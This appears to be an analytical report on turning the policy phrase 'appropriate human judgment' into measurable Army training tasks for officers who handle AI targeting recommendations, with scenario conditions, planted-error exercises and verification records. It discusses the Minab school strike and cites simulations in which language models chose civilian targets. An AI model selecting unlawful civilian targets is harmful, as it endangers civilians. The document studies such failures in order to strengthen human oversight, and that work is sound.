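None of the task titles in the 2008 manual mentions AI or rules of engagement. Two web searches on December 6, 2026, also found nothing usable. One was for entries in the Universal Joint Task List that name AI, and the other was for a separate task on rules of engagement or on deciding whether to shoot. This is only weak evidence that such tasks do not exist, because the searches did not cover the military's own task databases. A shoot/don't-shoot task would be a particularly useful precedent, because the soldier has seconds to decide and the evaluator already knows which figures are hostile.

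### Why the policy phrase is not a task

An older U.S. Army regulation defines a task as a specific action with "identifiable starting and ending points" that results in a measurable product. A written task statement has an action verb and an object, sometimes with a qualifying phrase. "Clear the weapon" meets the regulation's definition. "Exercise appropriate human judgment" has a verb and an object, but it is not a specific action, has no identifiable starting or ending point, and does not result in a measurable product.

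An evaluator cannot see anyone "exercise" judgment. An officer who stares at the screen for a minute may be weighing the evidence or thinking about something else. Exercising judgment has no clear start or end, because people do it all day, and the phrase does not identify a product. The directive's full wording, "appropriate levels", suggests a quantity but gives no unit.

The phrase is hard to use as a task partly because it combines different elements of a training requirement. "Exercise judgment" is meant to be the action, while "appropriate" is a standard placed in the task title. The phrase leaves out the conditions, although what counts as "appropriate" depends on them.

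By comparison, in a rifle task from a U.S. Army guide, the soldier is in combat and has a stoppage while engaging targets. The standard is to perform all the steps correctly, in sequence, within 30 seconds. The stoppage starts the task, and a stopwatch measures the time. A standard of "appropriate levels of marksmanship" would not specify the steps or the time limit.

Army instructors have a method for turning a broad wish into a task. *Examples of action words to use in a task statement*, part of a U.S. Army course for medical noncommissioned officers, describes a commander who expects to operate near water and wants soldiers who can save their own lives if they have to swim ashore. The commander then specifies that they should be able to swim at least a quarter of a mile, at first without gear and later with it. An instructor can score that swim on a training day, but can't score the purpose,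 which is that soldiers can save their own lives. The instructors' rule is that anyone should easily recognize when a soldier has accomplished the task.

For AI, the equivalent of the swim is deciding what to do with a particular recommendation. A simple task statement would be "Decide on an AI recommendation". The task starts when the recommendation appears and ends when someone records a decision to accept, change, reject or refer it. The record is the product. But if an officer is still thinking when the launcher drives away, she has recorded nothing, and the task as worded never ends. The statement therefore needs a second ending, when the opportunity expires, so that an evaluator can also score inaction. Inaction will sometimes have been the right choice, but the officer should have to say that she chose it.

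### A new task or new measures in old ones

A proponent could write "appropriate human judgment" as a stand-alone task, with its own number and outline, or add measures for it to the planning and targeting tasks that staffs already perform.

The main drawback of a stand-alone task is the work the Army would have to do first. *Systems Approach to Training Analysis* (2004), from the Army's Training and Doctrine Command, describes five kinds of analysis: needs, mission, collective task, job and individual task. A U.S. Army training regulation that cites the command's rules makes collective task analysis a "minimum essential requirement" before anyone develops training products for units. The analysts must specify how a unit performs the task and identify the individual tasks within it. These procedures are old and may have changed, but some analysis of this kind is hard to avoid. The Army would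 also have to choose a proponent for a task that involves intelligence, targeting and planning. Even then, a good rating would not count toward a brigade's training level unless headquarters put the task on the standard list.

In return, the staff would get more practice. Officers could work through dozens of recommendations on laptops in an afternoon, including many wrong ones, whereas a full targeting exercise might produce only a handful. Commanders would also receive a separate rating for how their staffs handle AI. But officers would know from the task's title that they were being graded on AI recommendations, so they would look for errors more carefully than they would at three in the morning during an exercise about something else.

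Embedded measures avoid that problem because the staff encounters the AI recommendation during its normal work. They also fit into training that brigades already do. However, a proponent has to amend several outlines and keep them consistent, instead of writing one.

Embedded measures can also have little effect on the overall rating. Suppose a targeting outline has 20 performance measures and the proponent adds three on AI. If the threshold for the top rating is 90%, the staff needs a GO on 21 of the 23, so it could fail two of the three AI measures and still reach the threshold if it passed everything else. The proponent could prevent this by marking the new measures as critical, but then the staff would lose its top rating for the whole targeting task if it missed just one of them, and a proponent might reasonably hesitate to do this. If an exercise includes no AI tool, the evaluator marks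 all three N/A and the staff's rating doesn't cover AI at all.

The Army has used both methods for ethics. "Resolve an Ethical Problem" is a stand-alone task for individuals, while an appendix to a U.S. Army pamphlet on moral leadership training places an ethical reasoning model inside the military decision-making process, which staffs use for planning. The same division would suit AI. One person can repeatedly practice checking an AI recommendation against an independent source, so that skill should be its own individual task. What the staff and commander do with the result belongs in the targeting and planning tasks, with at least one measure marked as critical so that they cannot ignore it.

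This would also make scoring strict at the level where the skill is simplest. Under the 2008 manual, a soldier must pass all the measures of an individual task, or all those the task specifies, to receive a GO.

### Candidate wordings

Operators, staffs and commanders do different things with the same recommendation, so they need different statements. The Senate version of Senator Mark Kelly's bill on human responsibility for weapons would similarly require the Secretary of Defense to develop specialized training tracks for operators, commanders and system supervisors, with certification in "human-machine teaming, not just system operation". A proponent could start from the following draft wordings.

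| Who | Task or step | Starts when | Ends when | What the evaluator can collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Check an AI recommendation against an independent source and accept, change, reject or refer it | The recommendation appears on the screen | The operator records a choice, or the time available runs out | The choice, the source checked and a one-line reason |
| Staff | Prepare a target nomination that identifies the AI's contribution and the evidence that supports or contradicts it | An AI recommendation enters the targeting process | The staff sends the nomination to the commander or drops it | The nomination, with the name of whoever checked each part |
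| Commander | Decide on a nomination that relies on AI, and state the reason and any remaining doubt | The staff presents the nomination | The commander approves, changes, rejects or refers it, or the time available runs out | The order or refusal, and the stated reason |

Here, "operator" means whoever works the decision-support tool. This is broader than the directive's definition, which covers someone who operates a weapon or platform. With only ninety seconds, one officer may perform both the operator's task and the staff's step, and the commander may have delegated the decision to her beforehand.

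An operator may have doubts about a software recommendation, but by the time it reaches the commander it can look like any other line on a slide. The wording for staffs is meant to prevent this by having the nomination identify what came from the software, so the commander can ask about it. The wording for commanders requires a reason because "approved" alone doesn't show how the commander reached the decision.

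None of these statements contains the word "judgment", and the swimming task does not contain "survival" either. The policy phrase can still serve as the general opening sentence of the standard.

### From the Senate's list to human behavior

Most of the system features in the Senate committee's draft defense bill, which is not law, correspond to something a person does. The table is based on the Arms Control Association's summary of those features. Every feature requires a designer to build something, and in the rows marked "designer only", training cannot make up for what the designer leaves out.

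| Feature in the Senate text | Matching human behavior | Who can satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision by human operators | Compares recommendations with independent evidence as the work proceeds (verification) | Designer and operator |
| Intervention | Changes or rejects a recommendation (override) | Designer and operator |
| Termination | Stops an action that has already begun, for example by withdrawing an approved target before the strike (override) | Designer and operator |
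| Fail-safe manual control | Recognizes that the system is unreliable and continues the work by hand | Designer and operator |
| Adequate monitoring data | Reads the data and reacts to it, but cannot create it | Designer only |
| Records of target selection data and logic | Adds the human decision and the reason for it, but cannot reconstruct the system's logic | Designer only |
| Compliance with law, rules of engagement and policy | Refers doubtful cases to the legal adviser or commander (escalation) | Designer, operator and commander |

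An evaluator cannot score termination without a time limit. The *SAM AI Bill* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office could help, because it defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed so that operators can intervene and terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". By that standard, stopping after such damage has occurred does not count, but a trainer would still have to decide how much damage is unacceptable in a given scenario.

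Manual control is only useful if the staff can still do the work manually. Kelly's bill would require "regular proficiency assessments in manual target identification", as well as in threat assessment and engagement procedures, so that operators can carry on when autonomous systems are unavailable or unreliable. The committee's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), includes a section titled "Assessment of artificial intelligence effects on warfighter skill retention and operational readiness", which calls only for a study, not a test of operators. A trainer doesn't need to wait for the study and could switch the tool off halfway through an exercise to see whether the staff can manage without it.

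The two rows marked "designer only" limit what any training standard can achieve. If the software displays a target and a confidence score but not the sensor data behind them, an officer may be unable to tell a sound recommendation from a bad one, however well trained she is. Giving her a NO GO in that case would blame her for the designer's choice. Jovana Davidovic, a professor at the University of Iowa who studies military ethics, told Small Wars Journal that developers' decisions increasingly drive outcomes as systems become more autonomous. A task developer must therefore state in the conditions what the tool shows its user. Another section of the Senate bill, on "derived sourcing requirements" for AI outputs, may help if, as its title suggests, it would require tools to identify where their outputs come from.

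The final law may also not require a record of what the operator did. Kelly's version would have systems record "human operator actions" as well as target data and decision logic, but the Arms Control Association's summary of the committee text mentions only the data and the logic. Without a record of the operator's actions, a reviewer could see what the software recommended but not whether anyone checked it. Units could provide that record by requiring officers to log their decisions, which is another reason to make the recorded decision the product of the task.

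Nothing on the Senate list is specifically about escalation. Legal compliance implies it, since doubtful cases would normally go to a legal adviser, but a system could have every listed feature and still have no button for sending a recommendation to someone else. Kelly's bill would let operators report concerns about a system's reliability without fear of reprisal. Those reports would help fix the software over the following months, but the bill would not give the officer anyone to call about the launcher. Trainers can therefore borrow less from the legislation for escalation than for the other behaviors.

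### The objection from context

Some will object that defining "appropriate" in a training task misunderstands the policy. The US government has defended the word as a flexible term, and if a proponent fixes its meaning, the staff may learn to meet the written standard when the situation calls for something else. Lushenko, an expert quoted in Small Wars Journal, says that concepts such as appropriate human judgment are open to interpretation and that the argument for building checks into the design of weapons complicates them further.

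The objection is right about the word "appropriate", but the task format can accommodate it, because a task has conditions for cases where the right performance depends on the circumstances. The Army wrote a task for enforcing media ground rules even though, as the manual cautions, these rules may change between levels of command and between garrison, field and deployment. The conditions of the task give the soldier a copy of his own command's rules.

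In the same way, the officer's task can stay the same while what counts as appropriate changes with the conditions. If she has ninety seconds and a live drone feed that the software did not use, the standard might be to compare the recommendation with the feed before accepting it. If she has ninety seconds and no feed, she cannot verify the recommendation, so she might have to refer the decision or reject the recommendation unless the commander has authorized such strikes in advance. If she has two hours, she might need two independent sources and a conversation with the legal adviser.

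A published standard can also be a minimum. In an older training plan for military intelligence units, the U.S. Army allowed leaders to raise the standards but not lower them. A similar rule would suit AI recommendations. The proponent would set the minimum for every staff, and a commander operating near a hospital could demand more.

Conditions can't fully answer the objection, because they cover only circumstances that a developer thought of and could describe, and others will arise in war. Experienced officers may also disagree about a case given identical information, for example over whether a valuable target justifies the risk to a nearby family. More detailed conditions would not settle that disagreement, and an evaluator who marked one answer wrong would only be enforcing a personal opinion. In such cases the standard should be whether the officer, before deciding, checked the facts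 she could, recognized that the decision was close, and took it to the person with the authority to make it.

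## Writing the conditions

If appropriate judgment depends on the circumstances, the developer of an AI task has to describe them in more detail than the Army usually does. The conditions for troop leading procedures, for example, do not cover the possibility that the order contains mistakes. With conditions like these, an evaluator would not know what the officer with ninety seconds had been able to check, so he could not judge whether she had checked enough.

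### What the developer has to specify

The developer should name the AI system and its version, because two versions of one product can make different mistakes. The developer should also describe what the screen shows. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, proposes a drill that a staff can do only if its tool displays four items: the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's identifier and a flag for where the data came from. Before a strike, the operator reads out these items, and the commander acknowledges each one before authorizing anything.

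A confidence score needs explanation too. In the article's opening scene, a commander has ninety seconds to decide on a recommendation with a confidence of 0.94. If the tool's scores are accurate, about six in a hundred recommendations with that score are wrong, but the commander can't tell whether they are accurate unless someone has compared them with results. The developer should therefore state what error rate testers measured, and for which targets and terrain, because a tool that rarely misidentifies a tank in open desert may often misidentify a truck in a town.

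The age and origin of the data matter just as much. A radar reading from twenty seconds ago and a database entry from 2015 can appear on the same map with the same symbol. Origin determines which checks count as verification. If the tool also uses the drone feed, an officer who looks at that feed may notice that the software misread the picture, but not that the picture itself is misleading.

Time available is easy to misstate if the condition gives only the total hours. A targeting cell with twelve hours to review 200 nominations has 3.6 minutes for each. Such a workload is plausible. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System. Staffs using such software can also be much smaller. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco,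 2026) reports that 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. If the total number of targets were the same, each person would be responsible for a hundred times as many.

The developer also has to say who is present, whom the officer can reach, and what each person may decide. The commander in the Australian scene has his own legal officer on one radio and a partner nation's on another. His own legal officer has thirty seconds to advise him. The partner also supplied the AI model, so the commander has to ask whose standard applies. Without these details, an evaluator could not score escalation, because an officer cannot refer a decision to someone out of contact.

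### Three statements from one matrix

The Cove article proposes that the Australian defense department publish a matrix with three dimensions. The first is the targeting phase, which can be surveillance and reconnaissance, target development, target acquisition, target engagement, or effects assessment. The second is tempo, which can be deliberate, dynamic, or time-sensitive. The third is the role of the AI, which can provide decision support, a recommendation, or a recommendation with execution. The matrix has 45 cells, each meant to hold its own standard, but the author deliberately left them all empty.

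A US proponent could borrow the matrix and start with the few cells that its staffs use most. But none of the dimensions covers data quality, so two exercises in the same cell could differ greatly in difficulty. The developer would have to specify data quality within each cell. The following statements do this for an imaginary tool, with invented figures.

For target development at a deliberate tempo, with the AI as decision support:

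> The targeting cell is preparing 30 nominations for strikes in 72 hours. Version 4.2 of the tool summarizes the intelligence on each site and lists its sources with their dates. In testing, 3 in 100 summaries contained a serious error. Some database records are more than five years old. The cell has last year's satellite images, which the tool does not use, and can get new ones within twelve hours. The intelligence officer, the legal adviser and a specialist in civilian harm are present. Only the commander may approve the list.

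For target acquisition at a dynamic tempo, with the AI making a recommendation:

> An enemy artillery battery will probably move within 40 minutes. Version 4.2 of the targeting tool recommends which vehicles to strike and shows a confidence score. In testing, 5 in 100 such recommendations were wrong. The tool's radar data are ten minutes old. The cell has a satellite image from this morning, which the tool does not use, and can have a drone overhead in five minutes. The legal adviser is available by radio. The operations officer may approve strikes that put no civilians at risk and must refer all others to the commander.

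For target engagement at a time-sensitive tempo, with the AI making a recommendation with execution:

> A suspected rocket launcher will probably move in ninety seconds. Version 4.2 of the tool recommends a strike, shows a confidence of 0.94 and sends the fire order as soon as an officer accepts. In testing, 5 in 100 such recommendations were wrong. The tool's radar data are twenty seconds old and come from a partner nation. A live drone feed, which the tool does not use, is on the next screen. The legal adviser needs thirty seconds to respond. The commander is out of contact but has authorized the officer to engage launchers more than 500 meters from any protected site.

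The 72 hours in the first statement match the lead time that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give for planning air sorties in the joint air tasking cycle.

Suppose that in each case an officer spends twenty seconds looking at the one independent image on hand, sees what she expects, writes "matches image" and accepts. In the ninety-second case this could be a GO. She used the only independent source available and, if the launcher is far enough from any protected site, acted within her authority. In the forty-minute case it should be a NO GO, because the battery could have moved since the morning and a drone was five minutes away. In the deliberate case it is plainly inadequate, because she had three days, could have ordered new images, and was in the same room as a specialist in civilian harm.

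Changing one condition can also reverse the trainee's grade. If the drone feed in the ninety-second case is an input to the tool, her glance at it no longer counts as verification. If the commander has not delegated authority to her, she is wrong to accept, however well she checked.

This creates an incentive to call everything urgent, since a short deadline reduces how much checking a staff must do. The law of war has a similar feature. As Human Rights Watch notes, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and what is feasible depends partly on the time they have. The developer can limit this abuse by requiring the conditions to give a reason for the deadline. A launcher about to drive off is a good reason, but a headquarters wanting a longer target list by evening is not, particularly when the target is a building.

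### Stale data and the Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed it to two American cruise missiles and reported 157 people killed, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). O'Connor puts the toll at 156, including 120 children. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by November 26, so unnamed officials are the source for much of the public account.

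There is strong evidence that the target record was about ten years out of date. The building had once been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cited an analysis of satellite imagery showing that workers added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, according to CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports. Human Rights Watch, citing The New York Times, says that officers at US Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

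The software's role is in dispute. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the error was probably ordinary human error and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* took the same view. But by the autumn, people involved in the Pentagon's review were telling Bloomberg, as EconoTimes summarizes it, that Maven had included the site among its recommended targets and that some Central Command staff had placed too much confidence in those recommendations. CCTV reported that some of these staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information, while a Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence.

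Other accounts take intermediate positions. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defense think tank RUSI, attributes the strike to human error over faulty historical data, but calls it almost certain that AI tools had some part in tracking, modeling or weaponeering for the target. The technology scholar Kevin Baker, quoted in Small Wars Journal, blames both the people who "failed to update a database" and those who built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal.

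Reports also differ on the role of the language model Claude, which was used with Maven. The New York Times reported that Claude helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It also rejected the possibility that the missiles hit the school by accident during an attack on the neighboring base, as *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) describes. This finding does not settle how the school got onto the list, because an outdated record could have led planners to aim at the building.

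A trainer can reproduce the stale record without resolving any of this. Semafor pointed out that reviewers with only the old information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current images with earlier ones. A second officer who reads the same record therefore adds almost nothing. The exercise conditions should give the date of each record and state whether the tool checks for old data, so that nobody assumes it does. They should also list the available specialists. Bloomberg reported that no civilian-harm specialist assessed the Minab site before the strike, and linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

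### Planting errors

A seeded error lets an evaluator see whether a staff would catch a record like the one for Minab. The exercise control team, which runs the scenario and knows the actual location of everything in it, starts with a correct recommendation and changes one thing. It then makes sure that the staff can reach the evidence of the error in the time available. Without that evidence, the staff could catch the error only by luck.

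Before the exercise, the team writes down what is wrong, where the contrary evidence is and which responses it will accept. Someone who has not seen the answers should try the case first to check that it is neither impossible nor obvious. The team should also include some correct recommendations that look odd, because otherwise a staff could score well by rejecting anything unusual.

A live language model may make mistakes that nobody planted, or produce a correct answer where the team wanted a wrong one. Replaying recorded outputs avoids both problems, but the staff then can't ask the model follow-up questions.

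| Seeded error | Example | Evidence that exposes it | Acceptable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale data | The tool lists a barracks that became a clinic four years ago | A recent image | Reject |
| Invented source | A language model cites an intelligence report that does not exist | The report archive | Set the claim aside until someone finds real support for it |
| Wrong unit | The tool assigns a strike to a friendly battery that has moved out of range | The battery's latest position report | Change the assignment |
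| Unlawful option | A draft plan includes an attack on a water plant that only civilians use | The list of protected sites | Reject and inform the legal adviser |

Different kinds of error call for different skills, so planting only one kind would leave most of the task untested. Errors in choosing the unit to strike a target are relevant because Maven also identified the friendly unit best placed to strike each one, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

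Experimental evidence supports planting unlawful options. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three commercial language models acting as national decision-makers. All three selected civilian objects as targets, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. The models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1) are now old, and Drinkall did not claim that the results predict how systems adapted for military use would behave, but the results do show that a fluent plan can contain an illegal strike.

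### How often to plant them

Psychologists have found that people miss rare things more often than common ones, even when the rare things are no harder to see. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, review work in which miss rates rose from 10% to between 30% and 40% solely because researchers made the item rarer. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports miss rates of 40% or more among untrained people when the item appears in 10% of trials or fewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which reducing the share of bags with a dangerous item from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible to this effect.

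According to Caruso and colleagues, people miss rare items mainly because they start to demand more evidence before reporting one, even though they can still tell it apart from everything else. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for rare or common items and attributed the misses to lapses of attention.

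None of these experiments involved a military staff or an AI recommendation. Their participants looked for shapes, weapons or tumors in pictures, while a staff officer also reads text and can ask colleagues. The effect may be quite a bit larger or smaller in a command post, but there is no obvious reason for it to disappear.

The exercise designer faces a trade-off between a realistic error rate and enough errors to assess the staff. Suppose the real tool is wrong 2% of the time and a staff handles 50 recommendations in an exercise. At that rate the designer would plant one error, and could learn very little about the staff from a single catch or miss. If the designer left the errors to chance, there would be a 36% chance of none. To get ten errors at the realistic rate, the staff would have to handle 500 recommendations, which would take twelve and a half hours at ninety seconds each.

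If the designer instead made 20 of the 50 recommendations wrong, the exercise would teach officers a habit of suspicion that doesn't suit the real tool. Suppose a warning sign, such as a blurred image, accompanies 60% of wrong recommendations and 20% of correct ones. When 40% of all recommendations are wrong, one with a blurred image has a 67% chance of being wrong, so rejecting it is sensible. When only 2% are wrong, as with the real tool, that chance is about 6%. This may well justify another look, but an officer who rejects every such recommendation will be mistaken about 94% of the time.

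Many countries partly address this problem at airports by requiring software that projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and tells the screener afterwards. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested a similar idea on 102 students looking for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary trials. In one round, the researchers added 50 trials with feedback. About half the students got these in a single block, and half of the added trials contained a T. The other students got them scattered among the ordinary trials, and all of them contained a T. Both groups found more of the rare Ts in the ordinary trials than they did without the extra trials, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

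*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that in an earlier experiment, bursts of frequent items improved detection but also raised false alarms. In a later experiment by Becker and colleagues with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials, so a staff that practices catching stale data might get no better at noticing invented sources. Planting test cases also may not be the best safeguard, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

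The airport method is also too dangerous for live targeting. Nobody is harmed when a screener misses a fictitious gun, but a staff that fails to notice that a target is fictitious could fire on whatever is really there. Seeded errors should be used only in exercises, and the control team has to remove them all from the database afterwards.

The best compromise is probably to separate practice from testing. In individual drills, officers would see many errors of every kind and learn the result at once. In staff exercises, the control team would plant only a few errors, at a rate as close to the real one as possible, and evaluators would combine results from several exercises until they had enough for a fair score. The drills shouldn't take place just before a graded exercise, because the expectation of frequent errors can carry over. Evaluators should also save their feedback for the end of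 the exercise. Caruso and colleagues cite several studies in which feedback after every decision made people more reluctant to report rare items, apparently because it showed them how rare the items were.

The tool's measured error rate should appear in the conditions that the staff reads, but only the evaluators should know how many errors the team planted. That number should vary between exercises and occasionally be zero.

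### When the software changes

The Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy on January 9 that requires the latest frontier models to reach users within 30 days of public release, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. If a vendor releases three models in a year, a staff that is evaluated annually could end the year three models past the one it trained on. Models can also change for reasons unrelated to performance. The Cove article cites the US government's attempt in February 2026 to end its contract with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and the litigation that followed.

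A rating earned with one model may not carry over to another. In Drinkall's simulations, Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90, so a staff used to one would face a different problem with the other. But repeating a full external evaluation after every software patch would be impossible, so the proponent needs a rule for which changes require one.

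| Change | New evaluation? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A new or retrained model | Yes | It may make different mistakes, or the same ones at a different rate |
| A new data source | Yes, for verification | A feed that the staff used as an independent check may now be part of the tool |
| Changes to the confidence score or list of sources | Yes, for verification and override | Officers may rely on information that has moved, disappeared or changed its meaning |
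| The tool starts sending orders when an officer accepts | Yes, in full | This is a different AI role in the matrix, and there is less time to stop a mistake |
| More recommendations per hour | Yes, if there is less time for each | The old rating came from a slower pace |
| A security patch or new colors | Usually not | Testers can replay saved cases to confirm that the outputs have not changed in substance |

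A staff's old rating can become misleading even when the model improves. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 5% are wrong, and the staff catches 90% of the errors. Of the 50 errors, five get through. An update then reduces the error rate to 1%, but because errors are now rarer, the staff catches only 60% of them. Of the 10 errors in the next 1,000 recommendations, four get through. The software makes one-fifth as many errors, but the number that get past the staff has hardly fallen, and the old 90% rating is no longer accurate. The percentages are illustrative, but the drop in the catch rate is about the size that psychologists have seen in the laboratory.

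For most updates, a short retest would be enough. In an afternoon, the staff could work through a saved set of recommendations, including each kind of seeded error, with the new version. Until the retest, the unit could use the Cove article's proposed flag for recommendations from a recently updated model. The flag would require additional documentation and could trigger a review afterwards, but it would not stop a strike, so it is weak protection for a staff that has never seen how the new model fails. A commander could also require a second independent source until the staff passes the retest.

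Australia's policy commits it to reviewing AI tools for compliance with international law when it acquires them, and the Cove article calls for a further review whenever someone updates, retrains or replaces the underlying model. In the United States, the House committee has similarly called for "rapid revalidation". If either government adopts such a trigger, the proponent could tie the staff's retest to it, so that lawyers, testers and staff all work from the same version.

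## Measuring verification

Once the conditions state what an officer could have checked, the evaluator has to find out what she did check. Verification means checking an AI recommendation against evidence that does not come from the same system. An evaluator can score it if the officer's record answers five questions:

- Which claim did she check?
- What source did she use?
- Could that source share the tool's mistake?
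- When did she start and finish?
- What did she do as a result?

For the suspected rocket launcher, a complete entry could be short: "Launcher at grid. Live drone feed, not used by tool. 20 seconds. Seen, facing north. Accepted." The direction is useful because it appears in the feed but not in the recommendation, so she could not have copied it from the tool. "Accepted" is a good answer to the last question. If a tool is usually right, most checks will confirm its output, and an evaluator who gave credit only for changes would teach officers to find fault.

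### What makes a source independent

An officer can test a source by supposing that the recommendation is wrong and asking whether whatever made it wrong would also make the source agree with it. Rereading the output fails this test. She might notice probabilities that add up to 130%, but a plan based on a false report can read just as well as one based on a true report. Reciting the confidence score also fails, because the tool produced the score. Opening a document that the tool used, like checking a drone feed that it shares with the officer, can reveal only that the tool misread its source. This is still worth recording as tracing, a step toward verification.

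Asking the same model again is more tempting because the answer comes with reasons. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to judge AI-generated answers about three science articles. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. Participants had the full article, the three most relevant passages, or an explanation they were told came from a different AI. The same model actually wrote both the answers and the explanations, and the researchers had instructed it to justify each answer.

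| What participants had | Seconds per correct judgment | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 64.7% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 41% |

The last column follows from the published averages. With 30% of answers wrong, the catch rate is 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6. Participants with the AI explanation were the fastest and about as confident as the others, but they missed more than half of the errors. Officers might do better, since they know their subject and have more at stake.

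Professionals can also go wrong when an AI chooses the sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, look at an AI's answer and citations, rate whether each citation supported the answer, and then answer again. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians who saw no support in the citations kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a citation supported the AI kept it in only 8 of 23.

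These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. Reading the citations was still worthwhile, because the AI was right far more often when at least one of them supported its answer. But a source the AI picked to support its own answer is not an independent check, even if it is a real textbook.

### Tracing one product claim by claim

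A real staff product shows how an officer would do this. *Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) describes a group of students at the Army's Command and General Staff College who used Claude in place of an intelligence officer during an exercise because they didn't have one. They gave it 40 scenario reports, one after another, and asked which of five courses of action the enemy was following. Claude estimated a 60–65% likelihood of an envelopment along one route, avenue 5, and a 30–35% likelihood of an attack along avenue 4. It also listed its evidence, including an estimate that more than 120 vehicles were moving toward avenue 5.

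Suppose a staff wants to place its main defense on avenue 5 because of this assessment. The officer first lists the claims and separates reports from interpretations and forecasts. The distinction matters because an operator can compare a label such as "tank" with sensor data, but nobody can know in advance whether an AI-generated course of action will work (Pfaff, *Fighting with Data*, 2026). Even if the plan fails, it may have been the best one available. The officer can therefore verify only the facts behind the forecast.

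She then marks as critical any claim that would change the commander's decision if it were false. She traces each critical claim to the original report and looks for a source that the tool did not have. The claims in the table come from the students' product, but the checks and results are invented.

| Claim | If it is wrong | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 120 vehicles of an enemy brigade's main body are moving toward avenue 5 | The main defense is in the wrong place | The radar report, then a new drone flight | The radar counted vehicles but did not identify the unit; the drone shows mostly supply trucks |
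| The enemy has heavy bridging equipment on avenue 4 | The staff overestimates the second attack | The original sighting, then a ground patrol | Confirmed |
| Air defense launchers are on avenue 5 | One supporting sign disappears | The original sighting | Traced, but not independently confirmed |
| Another brigade's seizure of a town is a real attack, and not a feint to hold defenders in place | The staff is too sure of its forecast | No single source can settle it | Recorded as an interpretation |
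| The envelopment is 60–65% likely | The commander gives it too much weight | Nothing to trace | Recorded as the model's estimate |

The last entry in her record describes what changed. She told the commander that the enemy's strength on avenue 5 was unconfirmed, and he held back his reserve. An evaluator can score every part of the record without deciding whether the commander's choice was right.

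The students did some of this themselves when they noticed that Claude had given the bridging equipment less weight than they did. A standard should encourage that kind of scrutiny. They also challenged Claude to prove its assertions when they disagreed with it. This can produce a good argument, but the argument comes from the same model, so it remains unverified until someone checks the original report.

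### Two Australian procedures

The Cove's article offers two draft procedures that an evaluator could watch. The first is the spoken call-and-response on the recommendation, confidence score, model and data origin. All four are on the tool's screen, so two people could complete the exchange flawlessly without looking at anything else.

The items are still useful. Repeating the recommendation ensures that both people are discussing the same target. The model's name helps a commander who knows the model's record, and the models in Drinkall's simulations differed almost fourfold in how often they chose civilian targets. The data's origin is the most valuable of the four, because the commander can see from it which sources cannot serve as an independent check. But none shows that anyone made that check. A fifth line would fix this, such as "Checked against the drone feed, launcher seen facing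 north" or "No independent source available". For urgent strikes, the article suggests a shorter exchange with a checklist for the commander to sign, which would be even easier to complete by rote.

The legal officer's script consists of five questions, which the article presents as examples for units to refine:

1. Is the target distinguishable as lawful on verification that is independent of the AI?
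2. Does the proportionality assessment hold against the estimate of collateral damage?
3. Where did the data come from, and which warning flags apply?
4. Do Australian rules of engagement authorize the strike, whatever the partner's standard?
5. What would you ask if you had ten more seconds?

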